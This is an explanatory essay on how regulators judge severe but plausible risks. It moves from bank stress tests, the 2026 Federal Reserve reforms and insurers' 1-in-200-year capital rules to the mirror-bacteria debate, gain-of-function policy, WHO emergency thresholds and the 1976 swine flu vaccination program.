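The Federal Reserve's "recession approach" uses a scenario that resembles the recessions the United States has had since the Second World War. It does not try to forecast the next one. Officials first decide how far unemployment rises in the scenario, then choose values for the other variables to match. The main figures for the last two tests come from the Federal Reserve's (2026) results report.

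| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

In both years unemployment peaks at 10%. Under a published guide, officials assume that unemployment rises by three to five points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. The assumed recession is therefore deeper when the economy is doing well. Unemployment must rise by 5.5 points if it starts at 4.5%, but a rise of three to five points is enough if it starts at 8%. A similar guide links house prices to incomes, so prices fall further in the scenario if they have risen faster than incomes.

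For other variables, such as the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, the guides proposed in 2025 give a range of values. In 2026 officials chose values in or near the most severe third of these ranges, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026). At the time, unemployment was close to its normal long-run level and share prices had risen about 41% in two years.

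The test assumes a worse recession when the economy looks healthy because banks can raise capital most easily in good years, which is also when they tend to make the loans that later go bad. If the test became milder in a boom, banks could run down their capital just before they needed it, while a harsher test in a slump might force them to cut lending and deepen the recession. Regulators can also raise a separate countercyclical buffer when credit grows unusually fast.

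### The 2026 results

The 32 banks in the 2026 test would lose nearly $708 billion in the scenario. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%, and every bank would stay above the minimum. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the 1.6-point fall was the smallest since the 2020 reform.

This is only modest evidence that banks have become safer. Loan losses were higher than in 2025, partly because banks had lent about 10% more, but higher projected interest income more than made up for them. That income was higher partly because banks' recent earnings had improved and partly because interest rates fell less in the scenario. Ten more banks took part than in 2025, so the two results are not fully comparable. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, also objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital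 Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that the Fed had weakened the test through several model changes, and he voted against the scenario for that reason.

The results did not change any bank's requirement. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on its models. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that the delay would allow it to "correct any deficiencies" in the models. Barr voted against the delay too, preferring buffers that reflected the banks' latest risks. A bank that took on much more risk during 2025 would therefore not need a larger stress capital buffer until 2027 at the earliest.

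### Whether banks should see the models in advance

The Federal Reserve had long published its scenarios and general descriptions of its models, but not enough detail for a bank to calculate its own result. In December 2024 it announced plans to disclose more. Banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the scenarios before they take effect, as American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models and proposed to seek comments each year on the scenario and any important model change.

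The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules for its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the rules. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. Barr, who cast the vote against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' ability to withstand losses.

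Supporters of publication can argue that a bank should be able to check the models because they help decide how many billions of dollars it must hold. The Federal Reserve argues that banks will plan better if they know how much capital a new line of business would require, and may lend more as a result. Publication also lets outside reviewers find problems. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) reports that one commenter could not reproduce several of the 2026 scenario's figures from the published documents. But the Federal Reserve received only five comments, so public comment may come from just a few specialists and interested companies.

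The main argument against publication is that banks will learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Suppose the model projects losses of 6% on credit cards and 3% on car loans, but the true risks are equal. A bank that can see the model has a reason to replace card lending with car loans, which lowers its capital requirement and leaves its risk unchanged. If every bank does this, all of them will have too little capital when car loans go bad. Under the new rules, large trading banks will face two different market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. This makes it harder to pass by preparing for a single shock, although banks will still see both in advance.

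Barr makes a different objection, that requiring public comment before changing a model will cause the tests to "stagnate". The Federal Reserve could reduce gaming by publishing each model only after using it, and could reduce stagnation by publishing its models but changing them without waiting for comments. The freeze on buffers until 2027 supports Barr's concern, though it may be a one-time effect of introducing the new system.

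Some critics would stop using the test to set capital requirements. Barr favours making it nonbinding and raising minimum capital instead, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would use stress tests to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then try unusual scenarios without a dispute over what each would cost the banks, but banks could more easily ignore the results.

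### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

One American stress test had already failed because it was not kept up to date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. In 1992 Congress told their regulator to make them hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. The regulator took until 2001 to finish the rule, which included a detailed public model for calculating the losses.

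Both companies still met the requirement in early 2008. That September the government took control of them to prevent their collapse, and it eventually provided about $190 billion in support.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen identified two main faults in the test, each of which made the projected losses much too low. First, the regulator never updated the model or re-estimated its parameters while the rule was in force. By the mid-2000s lenders were making many more loans with small down payments or without checking borrowers' incomes, and older mortgages were a poor guide to how these would perform. Second, the fall in house prices in the scenario was too mild.

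The first fault supports Barr's warning, because the model was part of a regulation and the regulator could change it only through a slow public process. It does not prove that public models must become outdated, since the regulator had several years to propose an update and the Federal Reserve now plans to review its models every year. The case is a good reason to check how often supervisors revise a published model and how long each revision takes.

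Secrecy would not have fixed the second fault. House prices had fallen sharply in some regions, but the United States had not had a large national fall since the Great Depression. Many people therefore thought one was implausible until prices fell by more than a quarter after 2006.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing scenario

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of a risk that was already visible. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. The Federal Reserve then raised its main rate from near zero to over 4% during 2022. Older bonds lose value when rates rise, because investors can buy new ones that pay more. By the end of that year, the bonds that the bank planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a loss nearly as large as its equity of about $16 billion.

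On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling other bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

The bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It had grown past $100 billion in assets in 2021, but new entrants were allowed time before their first test, and the bank's was not due until 2024. Taking the test earlier would probably not have revealed the problem. In the 2022 scenario, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Long-term bonds gain value when those rates fall, so the bank's most dangerous investment would have appeared to protect it against losses.

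A scenario with rising rates might not have revealed the bank's weakness either. Under the accounting rules, a bank does not deduct a bond's fall in market value from its capital if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. Banks of this size could also leave out unrealized losses on bonds they were willing to sell. The capital ratio could therefore look healthy even when depositors had good reason to leave. This bank also failed in two days, while the test measures whether a bank can absorb losses over two years.

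After the failure, the Federal Reserve ran extra scenarios in 2024 that included rising interest rates and more expensive deposits, but they did not affect any bank's capital requirement. Rates fall again in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios. According to the 2026 results report, banks gained less on their bonds than a year earlier because rates fell by less. Falling rates may be reasonable for a typical recession, but they let a bank pass without showing that it could survive a sharp rise in rates. Supervisors have to look for that weakness in other ways, or add a second binding scenario and accept that some banks will need more capital.

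### Measuring "severe but plausible"

European supervisors also want a scenario that is severe enough to test the banks but still plausible. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025), an article published by the European Central Bank, proposed several ways to measure this for the tests of banks across the European Union.

The simplest method compares the scenario with past crises. Each variable scores 0 if it is as bad as in an average mild episode and 100 if it is as bad as in the worst episode. If output fell by 2% in the average mild recession and by 6% in the worst recession, a scenario with a 5% fall would score 75. Economists can then average the scores, or give more weight to the variables that reduced banks' capital most in earlier tests. By these scores, the last two European scenarios, for 2023 and 2025, were the most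 severe so far.

Scoring each variable separately can miss an implausible combination, such as a deep recession in which house prices soar. The second method therefore uses a statistical model of how eight variables, including output, unemployment and share prices, have moved together. The model treats the economy as subject to random shocks, and economists measure how far the usual pattern of shocks must shift to turn the central forecast into the scenario. They express this *divergence measure* as the bias of a coin, where 0.5 is a fair coin and means no shift, and values near 1 mean an enormous shift. It was 0.81 for the 2020 scenario, about 0.93 for 2023 and about 0.90 for 2025. The article treats 0.8 as a sensible lower limit for a severe but plausible scenario.

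The third method, *growth-at-risk*, starts from the financial stress in the scenario, measured by indicators such as share prices and bond yields. Economists estimate the range of economic growth that usually follows such stress, then check where the scenario's growth falls in the bad end of that range, for example near the worst 5% or 10% of outcomes. By this measure the 2025 scenario was more severe than the 2023 one, the opposite of the divergence measure's ranking. The 2023 scenario began at a time of high financial stress, when a deep recession was less surprising. Supervisors who describe a scenario as harsher than an earlier one therefore need to specify the measure they are using.

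None of these methods shows how much a given bank would lose. Figueres and colleagues emphasize that a severe recession may do little damage to banks that are not exposed to it, while a milder one can ruin banks with the wrong investments. Higher interest rates, for example, can hurt the economy while raising many banks' profits, but they destroyed Silicon Valley Bank.

### Whether plausibility is probability under another name

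Judging whether a scenario is plausible is to some extent judging its probability. Figueres and colleagues describe plausibility as the likelihood of an extreme event, and both of their forward-looking measures use probability distributions. Officials who include a 30% fall in house prices but leave out a 90% fall presumably do so because they think the second is far less likely, even if they never mention probability.

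Anyone can also roughly estimate the scenario's probability from the historical record. US unemployment has reached 10% in three episodes since 1948 (the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020), or about once every 26 years. The full 2026 scenario must be rarer, because it also includes a 58% fall in share prices, which has not happened since the 1930s, although 2007–09 came close.

But supervisors can work with a much rougher estimate of this probability than asteroid trackers need for theirs. Suppose extra bank capital costs the economy $10 billion a year and would halve the losses from a $2 trillion crisis. By the cost-loss rule, the capital is worthwhile if the chance of the crisis is above 1% a year, so an economist who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 5% can agree on the requirement.

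An exact figure would also be hard to believe. Figueres and colleagues note that in a model of this size, a single shock of ten standard deviations would give a divergence of 0.9, about the same as the 2025 scenario. On a bell curve, a shock that large has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. But the same divergence could come from 96 shocks, one for each of the eight variables in each of 12 quarters, each about one standard deviation worse than usual. Shocks of that size are common on their own, and in a real crisis one often leads to the next. The measure is useful for comparing scenarios, but converting it into the chance of a recession would be a mistake.

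A more serious problem is that all three methods use past data to judge plausibility. That makes sense for recessions, which have happened many times, but it is a poor way to judge a disaster without precedent, because the lack of earlier cases would count against including it. One commenter on the 2026 scenario called it too severe and implausible in current market conditions. In 2005, someone could have made the same complaint about a scenario with a national housing collapse. Supervisors can partly guard against excluding such disasters by also asking what would make a bank fail, and only then considering whether that could happen. For Silicon Valley Bank, the answer would have been a rise in interest rates and a run by its depositors.

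### Insurers and the 1-in-200-year loss

The European Union's capital rules for insurers specify a probability. Under Solvency II, in force since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of covering its losses over the next year. Losses should exceed that capital only once in 200 years.

An insurer that holds exactly the required amount has about a 5% chance of suffering a loss of this size at least once in a decade. Among 200 such insurers, an average of one a year would suffer such a loss, but the losses would cluster in some years because a market crash or a pandemic would hit many insurers at once.

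Most insurers calculate the requirement with a standard formula, which sets a loss for each type of risk and then combines them. Suppose a company could lose €40 million from insurance claims and €30 million from its investments in a 1-in-200 year for each. Both are unlikely to be that bad in the same year, so the company needs less than €70 million. If the assumed correlation between the two is 0.25, the formula gives

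√(40² + 30² + 2 × 0.25 × 40 × 30) ≈ €56 million

The €14 million saving depends on the correlation, which may be much higher in a crisis than in the years regulators used to estimate it.

With an explicit probability, a regulator can hold different risks to the same standard. A storm insurer and a life insurer face different disasters, but a regulator can ask both to survive 199 years out of 200. Supervisors who describe a recession without giving its probability can't easily say whether it is as demanding as a hypothetical earthquake or cyberattack.

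Evidence for a 1-in-200-year loss is scarce. Forty years of data have only about an 18% chance of containing a year that bad, so regulators have to extrapolate from milder years. The standard formula assumes that shares listed in developed countries fall by 39%, with an adjustment of up to ten percentage points that makes the fall larger after prices have risen. The adjustment has the same purpose as making the American scenarios harsher in good times. The 39% fall is much smaller than the 58% in the Federal Reserve's scenario, but the two figures cover different periods and belong to different calculations.

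The number is most reliable for risks with long, stable records, such as ordinary deaths among millions of policyholders. For a pandemic, the formula assumes 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 insured people within a year. Regulators had only a few severe pandemics to estimate that figure from, and most happened before modern medicine.

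## Acting on a plausible mechanism: biosecurity

Insurance regulators can study past pandemics, but nobody has ever made mirror bacteria, so there is no record of them to study. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make them. They described a way these organisms could cause a disaster and considered it plausible enough to justify stopping, though they did not calculate its probability.

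### From known biology to possible harm

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Its parts would work together normally but would fit badly with the molecules of other organisms.

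Adamala and colleagues begin their argument with the immune system, which recognizes microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist the enzymes that cut an invader's proteins into fragments that immune cells can recognize, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. An immune system might therefore respond weakly or too late to a mirror bacterium.

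Bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. If it failed to kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Most pathogens need special adaptations to infect a particular species, but mirror bacteria might not, so they could infect a wide range of animals and plants.

The rest of the argument is that mirror bacteria could spread outdoors like an invasive species with few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators and natural antibiotics might not affect them either. They would have food, because some nutrients have no handedness. As they spread, they could repeatedly expose people, livestock and crops to infection. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

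Some of these steps rest on experiments and others on extrapolation. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. One former mirror-cell researcher, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, explained in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the project team had no expertise in ecology or medicine, so it could not notice the danger. Scientists who give up their own project have little reason to exaggerate its risks, which makes their judgment more credible but adds no evidence about the bacteria.

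### Putting the burden on those who say it is safe

Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. The recommendation covers even bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, because such safeguards can fail and other people could remove them. Adamala and colleagues also want controls on some of the steps that lead to mirror organisms, but no new limits on most research into mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines.

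Under the cost-loss rule, a plausible mechanism might be enough to justify acting. Suppose a mirror-life catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a ban on making the organisms would halve the chance of one. If the ban sacrificed $10 billion in benefits, it would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 0.02%. The benefits look small, since chemists can make mirror-image molecules without mirror bacteria.

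If the ban also stopped a great deal of medical and biological research, at a cost of $1 trillion, the threshold would rise to 2%. Someone who put the danger at 0.1% and someone who put it at 10% could agree on the narrow ban but not on the broad one. The figures are invented, but in the real debate, too, hardly anyone defends making mirror bacteria, and people disagree mainly about how much other research to restrict.

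Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, similarly argue for acting early because the risks are too serious to wait and "the costs of action are small". They add that a German government advisory committee on biological safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. The committee's support is stronger evidence than another endorsement from the group behind that analysis, to which Relman belongs.

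### What the critics dispute

Some chemists who make mirror-image molecules think that restrictions on their field would be premature. No laboratory can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts, and a mirror cell would be far harder. They argue that if such a distant danger justified limits on basic research, the same reasoning would justify limits across chemistry, physics and computer science. They also warn that restrictions might deprive patients of new drugs. They accept a ban on organisms that could endanger health or the environment, and would review the rules as knowledge grows. They would treat the first ordinary cell assembled from parts as a checkpoint, and think governments would still have time to act after that.

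A checkpoint gives up little now and keeps open the option of stopping later. It works only if governments can agree on rules faster than scientists can go from the checkpoint to making the organism. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Six countries agreed in January 1946 that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy, but the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1970.

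In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a scientist at the research institute RAND objects to checkpoints for a different reason. People who want to cause a catastrophe could not do the groundwork for mirror life alone, but they could use groundwork that others had published. Legitimate researchers would therefore have to stop well short of creating mirror life, even if this meant losing some useful science. This is a sound reason to stop early, but it moves the proposal toward the broad ban, which would require a higher probability of danger to justify.

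A presentation to the US National Academies challenged two assumptions on which most of the danger depends: that mirror bacteria would have few predators, and that immune systems would not recognize them. Some microscopic predators eat whatever they can filter from the water, whatever its handedness. Many animals and plants make small antimicrobial proteins that rely more on electric charge than on shape to attack bacteria. And the tools that an existing pathogen uses to infect people would not work in a mirror version, because they have to fit human molecules.

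The slides also reported a growth experiment. Researchers cannot feed ordinary nutrients to a mirror bacterium, but they can feed mirror-image nutrients to an ordinary bacterium, which by symmetry should grow just as badly. A soil bacterium grew far worse on mirror-image nutrients than on ordinary ones. The presentation described this species as an extreme case and concluded that the probability of catastrophe was "likely much lower than has been argued". It called for much more research before anyone considered a moratorium.

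These points weaken the case that disaster is certain, but Adamala and colleagues never claimed that it was. They had already answered the point about infection tools, since their concern is bacteria that kill by multiplying unchecked. The slides themselves leave open the possibility of some mirror infections in hospitals. "Much lower" could mean a fall from 10% to 1%, which would undermine the case for a broad ban on research but not the case for a narrow one.

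### Whether mirror bacteria could find enough food

In 2026, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues examined the argument about food with a mathematical model. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* modelled what would happen if a few mirror bacteria entered an established community of ordinary ones.

In their simplest model, both kinds compete for one nutrient. Ordinary bacteria take it up at rate α and die at rate δ. They multiply until they have reduced the nutrient to the level Z at which growth just balances death:

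α × Z = δ, so Z = δ / α

The mirror bacteria arrive to find that amount left over. If they take up the nutrient at rate α′ and die at rate δ′, their numbers grow only if α′ × Z is greater than δ′, which means

α′ / α > δ′ / δ

Suppose mirror bacteria can use the nutrient only 40% as well as ordinary bacteria. If both die at the same rate, the right side is 1 and the mirror bacteria disappear. But if predators and viruses cause three quarters of the deaths among ordinary bacteria, and mirror bacteria escape both, the right side falls to 0.25 and the mirror bacteria spread.

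The abstract of the preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) emphasized the first result and concluded that mirror life "might face severe limitations". In July 2026 six scientists, several of whom had co-written the original warning, replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026) that the second result was the important one. They pointed out that many of the preprint's main models assumed equal death rates, and that invasion became possible once the models included predators that attack only ordinary bacteria. They argued that such attacks are often the main cause of bacterial death in soils, surface waters and animal bodies.

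Agashe and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and the preprint's supplement states the same condition. Both sides now agree on what to measure. How likely invasion is in a real pond or gut depends on the two ratios there, and critics may still be right that mirror bacteria would escape fewer predators than the warning assumes.

The preprint also cited the absence of natural mirror life as evidence that mirror life could not survive on Earth. Agashe and colleagues called this a weak inference, because evolution has no route from ordinary life to mirror life. Mirror organisms would be absent whether or not they could survive, so their absence is almost no evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

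### Testing the danger without making the organism

The most direct way to show that mirror bacteria are harmless would be to make some and see what they do, which the proposed standard forbids. If no other evidence could count as compelling, the standard's condition could never be met and the rule would be a permanent ban.

Adamala and colleagues reply that researchers can study mirror-image molecules, and their effects on the immune system, without building any bacteria. The symmetry that the growth experiment relied on also lets researchers test whether an antibiotic would kill a mirror bacterium, by trying the antibiotic's mirror image on an ordinary bacterium. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports this test for four antibiotics. The mirror-image drugs had very little effect, so the ordinary versions would probably fail against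 mirror bacteria.

In the same study, Kleinman and colleagues also concluded that the immune system recognizes mirror-image protein fragments poorly. A reviewer objected that the ordinary fragments had not produced a measurable response either. If neither version provokes a response, the experiment cannot show that the mirror version is harder to detect.

Tests on separate molecules will always leave some doubt about how a whole organism would behave. But the catastrophe requires a chain of events, so showing that one essential step would fail is enough to show that it won't happen. Strong evidence that immune systems in many species can clear mirror-image bacterial material would rule out most of the danger of mass infection, even if nobody knew how the bacteria would fare in soil. Ruling out harm to ecosystems would take separate evidence.

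Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much evidence would be compelling. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% probability that mirror bacteria are dangerous, and immune cells from many species then respond strongly to mirror-image material. If that result had a 60% chance of occurring if the bacteria were harmless and a 5% chance if they were dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1/12, and the probability of danger falls to about 0.9%, still far above the 0.02% threshold for the narrow ban. Three equally strong results would bring it below the threshold, but only if they came from tests of different things, because three versions of one experiment could share the same flaw.

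Nobody has yet set such a figure for mirror life. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo pointed out that the organizers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing called for a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", without defining one. She thought a moratorium without criteria for ending it was a prohibition in disguise. Requiring "compelling evidence" has the same weakness until supporters of that standard say which experiments, with which results, would satisfy them.

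Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is trying to get the experiments done. The centre has listed questions to investigate, with grants to support the work, and chose experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Fady considers immune recognition the next thing to check and thinks checking it should not be hard.

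### What institutions have done

Several organizations have accepted the argument in principle. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has gone furthest by recommending a precautionary global moratorium, though it has no power to enforce one. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026), the WHO agrees that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits. It quotes the "compelling evidence" standard but does not call for a moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can create a mirror organism.

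Funders have the most direct control because the work would take large investments. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells. Ireland reports that several American funders have since ruled out paying for such work, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

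Governments have done much less. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. One reason is that the danger seems far away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November, suggests that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people consulted felt it was too early to act, and asked what signs showed that it was too early. Officials who cannot name those signs will have trouble recognizing when it is time to act.

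So far, a plausible mechanism has been enough for statements and voluntary refusals to fund, but not for law. Statements and refusals impose little burden, so this fits the rule that less burdensome measures need less evidence. However, a law that banned only the making of mirror bacteria would also impose little burden.

### Research that makes known pathogens more dangerous

The United States has tried several times to decide who bears the burden of proof for experiments on pathogens that already exist. In 2011 two laboratories, one American and one Dutch, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Bird flu had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work.

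The government learned of the experiments when the laboratories submitted their papers. A federal advisory board first recommended withholding the exact mutations, then supported publishing revised versions. By then the viruses existed, so the board could advise only on who should read about them. In effect, the burden of proof had been on the critics, who learned of the experiments too late to meet it.

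In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, pending a study of the risks and benefits. When the pause ended in December 2017, the health department began to review proposals that could create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to find that the expected benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well.

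This put the burden of proof on the researchers, but only after the funding agency had decided that a project belonged in the category. The department went on to review only a handful of projects, so the strict standard of proof had little effect.

On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order replacing it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House science office wrote a new policy. That July, the National Institutes of Health identified more than 40 projects that might qualify, including studies of tuberculosis, and moved to suspend them. The science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline, so scientists whose work had stopped had to prove it was safe without knowing what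 evidence would be enough.

Better estimates of the risks and benefits would help, but they are hard to get. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the advisory board in 2011, told the National Academies workshop that estimates of the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic are very uncertain, partly because nobody knows whether laboratories report all their accidents. The benefits of the research may take decades to appear, so neither its supporters nor its critics can easily meet a burden of proof.

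### When an outbreak becomes an international emergency

Unlike mirror bacteria, natural outbreaks provide evidence as they unfold, but the disease keeps spreading while people collect that evidence. If cases double every week, an outbreak of 100 cases grows to 1,600 in four weeks.

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, deal with this by setting a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for declaring an emergency. A government that detects an unusual event has to answer four questions:

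- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If a country answers yes to any two of the questions, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus or human infection with a new type of influenza requires notification.

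The WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is a *public health emergency of international concern*. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. These criteria contain no numbers, and the director-general can overrule the committee of experts that gives advice. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox, although nine members of the committee opposed it and six supported it.

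Critics have accused the WHO of both overreacting and reacting too slowly. It declared an emergency over a new influenza virus in April 2009, within days of learning that the virus was spreading, and many people later complained that it had exaggerated a fairly mild pandemic. It announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic killed more than 11,000.

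Amendments in force since 19 September 2025, which the United States has rejected, add a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*. To qualify, an emergency must involve a communicable disease and require rapid, fair and stronger international action. The disease must also be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so.

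The words "at high risk" let the WHO declare a pandemic emergency based on a forecast, instead of waiting until hospitals are overwhelmed. But it has to judge what "high" means, and careful experts could disagree about that as easily as they did about mpox. A declaration at either level lets the WHO issue recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

### The swine flu program of 1976

The best-known false alarm in public health began with good evidence of an unusual event. In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu. One of them, David Lewis, left his sickbed to join a night march and died on 4 February. Most of the sick recruits had that winter's ordinary strain, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in several samples, including Lewis's. Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with it, and blood tests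 later suggested that it had infected about 200 more.

Experts had reason to worry. The virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least half a million Americans. Most people under 50 had no antibodies against the new virus, and it had clearly passed from person to person. New strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and both times most of the vaccine had arrived too late. But nobody found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, where it disappeared within weeks.

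The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. They agreed that a pandemic was possible but did not state a probability. According to later accounts, the experts' private estimates ranged from 2% to 20%. Manufacturers had to start work within weeks to have enough vaccine by autumn. The CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and organize a campaign to give it, arguing that it was better to risk unnecessary spending than unnecessary deaths.

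The advice became more certain as it moved up through the government. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget office that there was evidence that a major epidemic would come in the autumn, and that projections showed a million American deaths. On 24 March President Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. Ford asked for objections and heard none. That day he announced on television that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

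No pandemic appeared that spring, or during the southern hemisphere's winter, when flu normally spreads there. Trials showed that children would need two doses. Sabin changed his mind and argued for storing the vaccine. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the program stalled. Then a mysterious pneumonia killed 29 people connected with a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. Scientists later traced it to a bacterium unrelated to flu and named it Legionnaires' disease, but the scare still acted as a warning shot and helped persuade Congress in August to make the government liable for claims.

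Vaccinations began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and several states suspended their programs. Investigators found no connection between the vaccine and the deaths. When millions of old people receive an injection, some will die the same day by chance, and officials had done little to prepare the public for this.

In November doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. The government halted the program on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. Later analysis put the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 vaccinations. That risk would have been small compared with the danger of a pandemic like that of 1918, which killed more than one American in 200. But there was no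 pandemic, so the vaccine caused harm without any benefit.

### Making a vaccine and giving it

The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. Their 1978 study, *The Swine Flu Affair*, criticized experts for being too confident in theories built on little evidence, and officials for failing to question them. One of its main findings was that the government had decided more in March than it needed to.

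Manufacturers had to start production that spring, but the decision to vaccinate healthy people could wait until autumn. Sencer's plan treated these as a single decision, though they required different evidence. Producing the vaccine unnecessarily would waste money, while vaccinating people unnecessarily could injure them and damage trust in later programs.

The decision to make the vaccine was sound under the cost-loss rule. At a 2% probability of a pandemic, the lowest of the experts' estimates, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the vaccine would prevent at least $6.75 billion in losses in a pandemic. A repeat of 1918 could easily have cost more. The absence of a pandemic does not show the decision was wrong, because even at a 20% probability, a false alarm was the most likely outcome.

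By October the evidence for a pandemic was weaker. Suppose officials had started with a 10% probability that the virus could cause a pandemic, and that such a virus would have had an 80% chance of causing a visible outbreak somewhere in the world by then. The months without one would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 2%. Stockpiling would have let the government wait for the first outbreak before exposing anyone to the vaccine's side effects.

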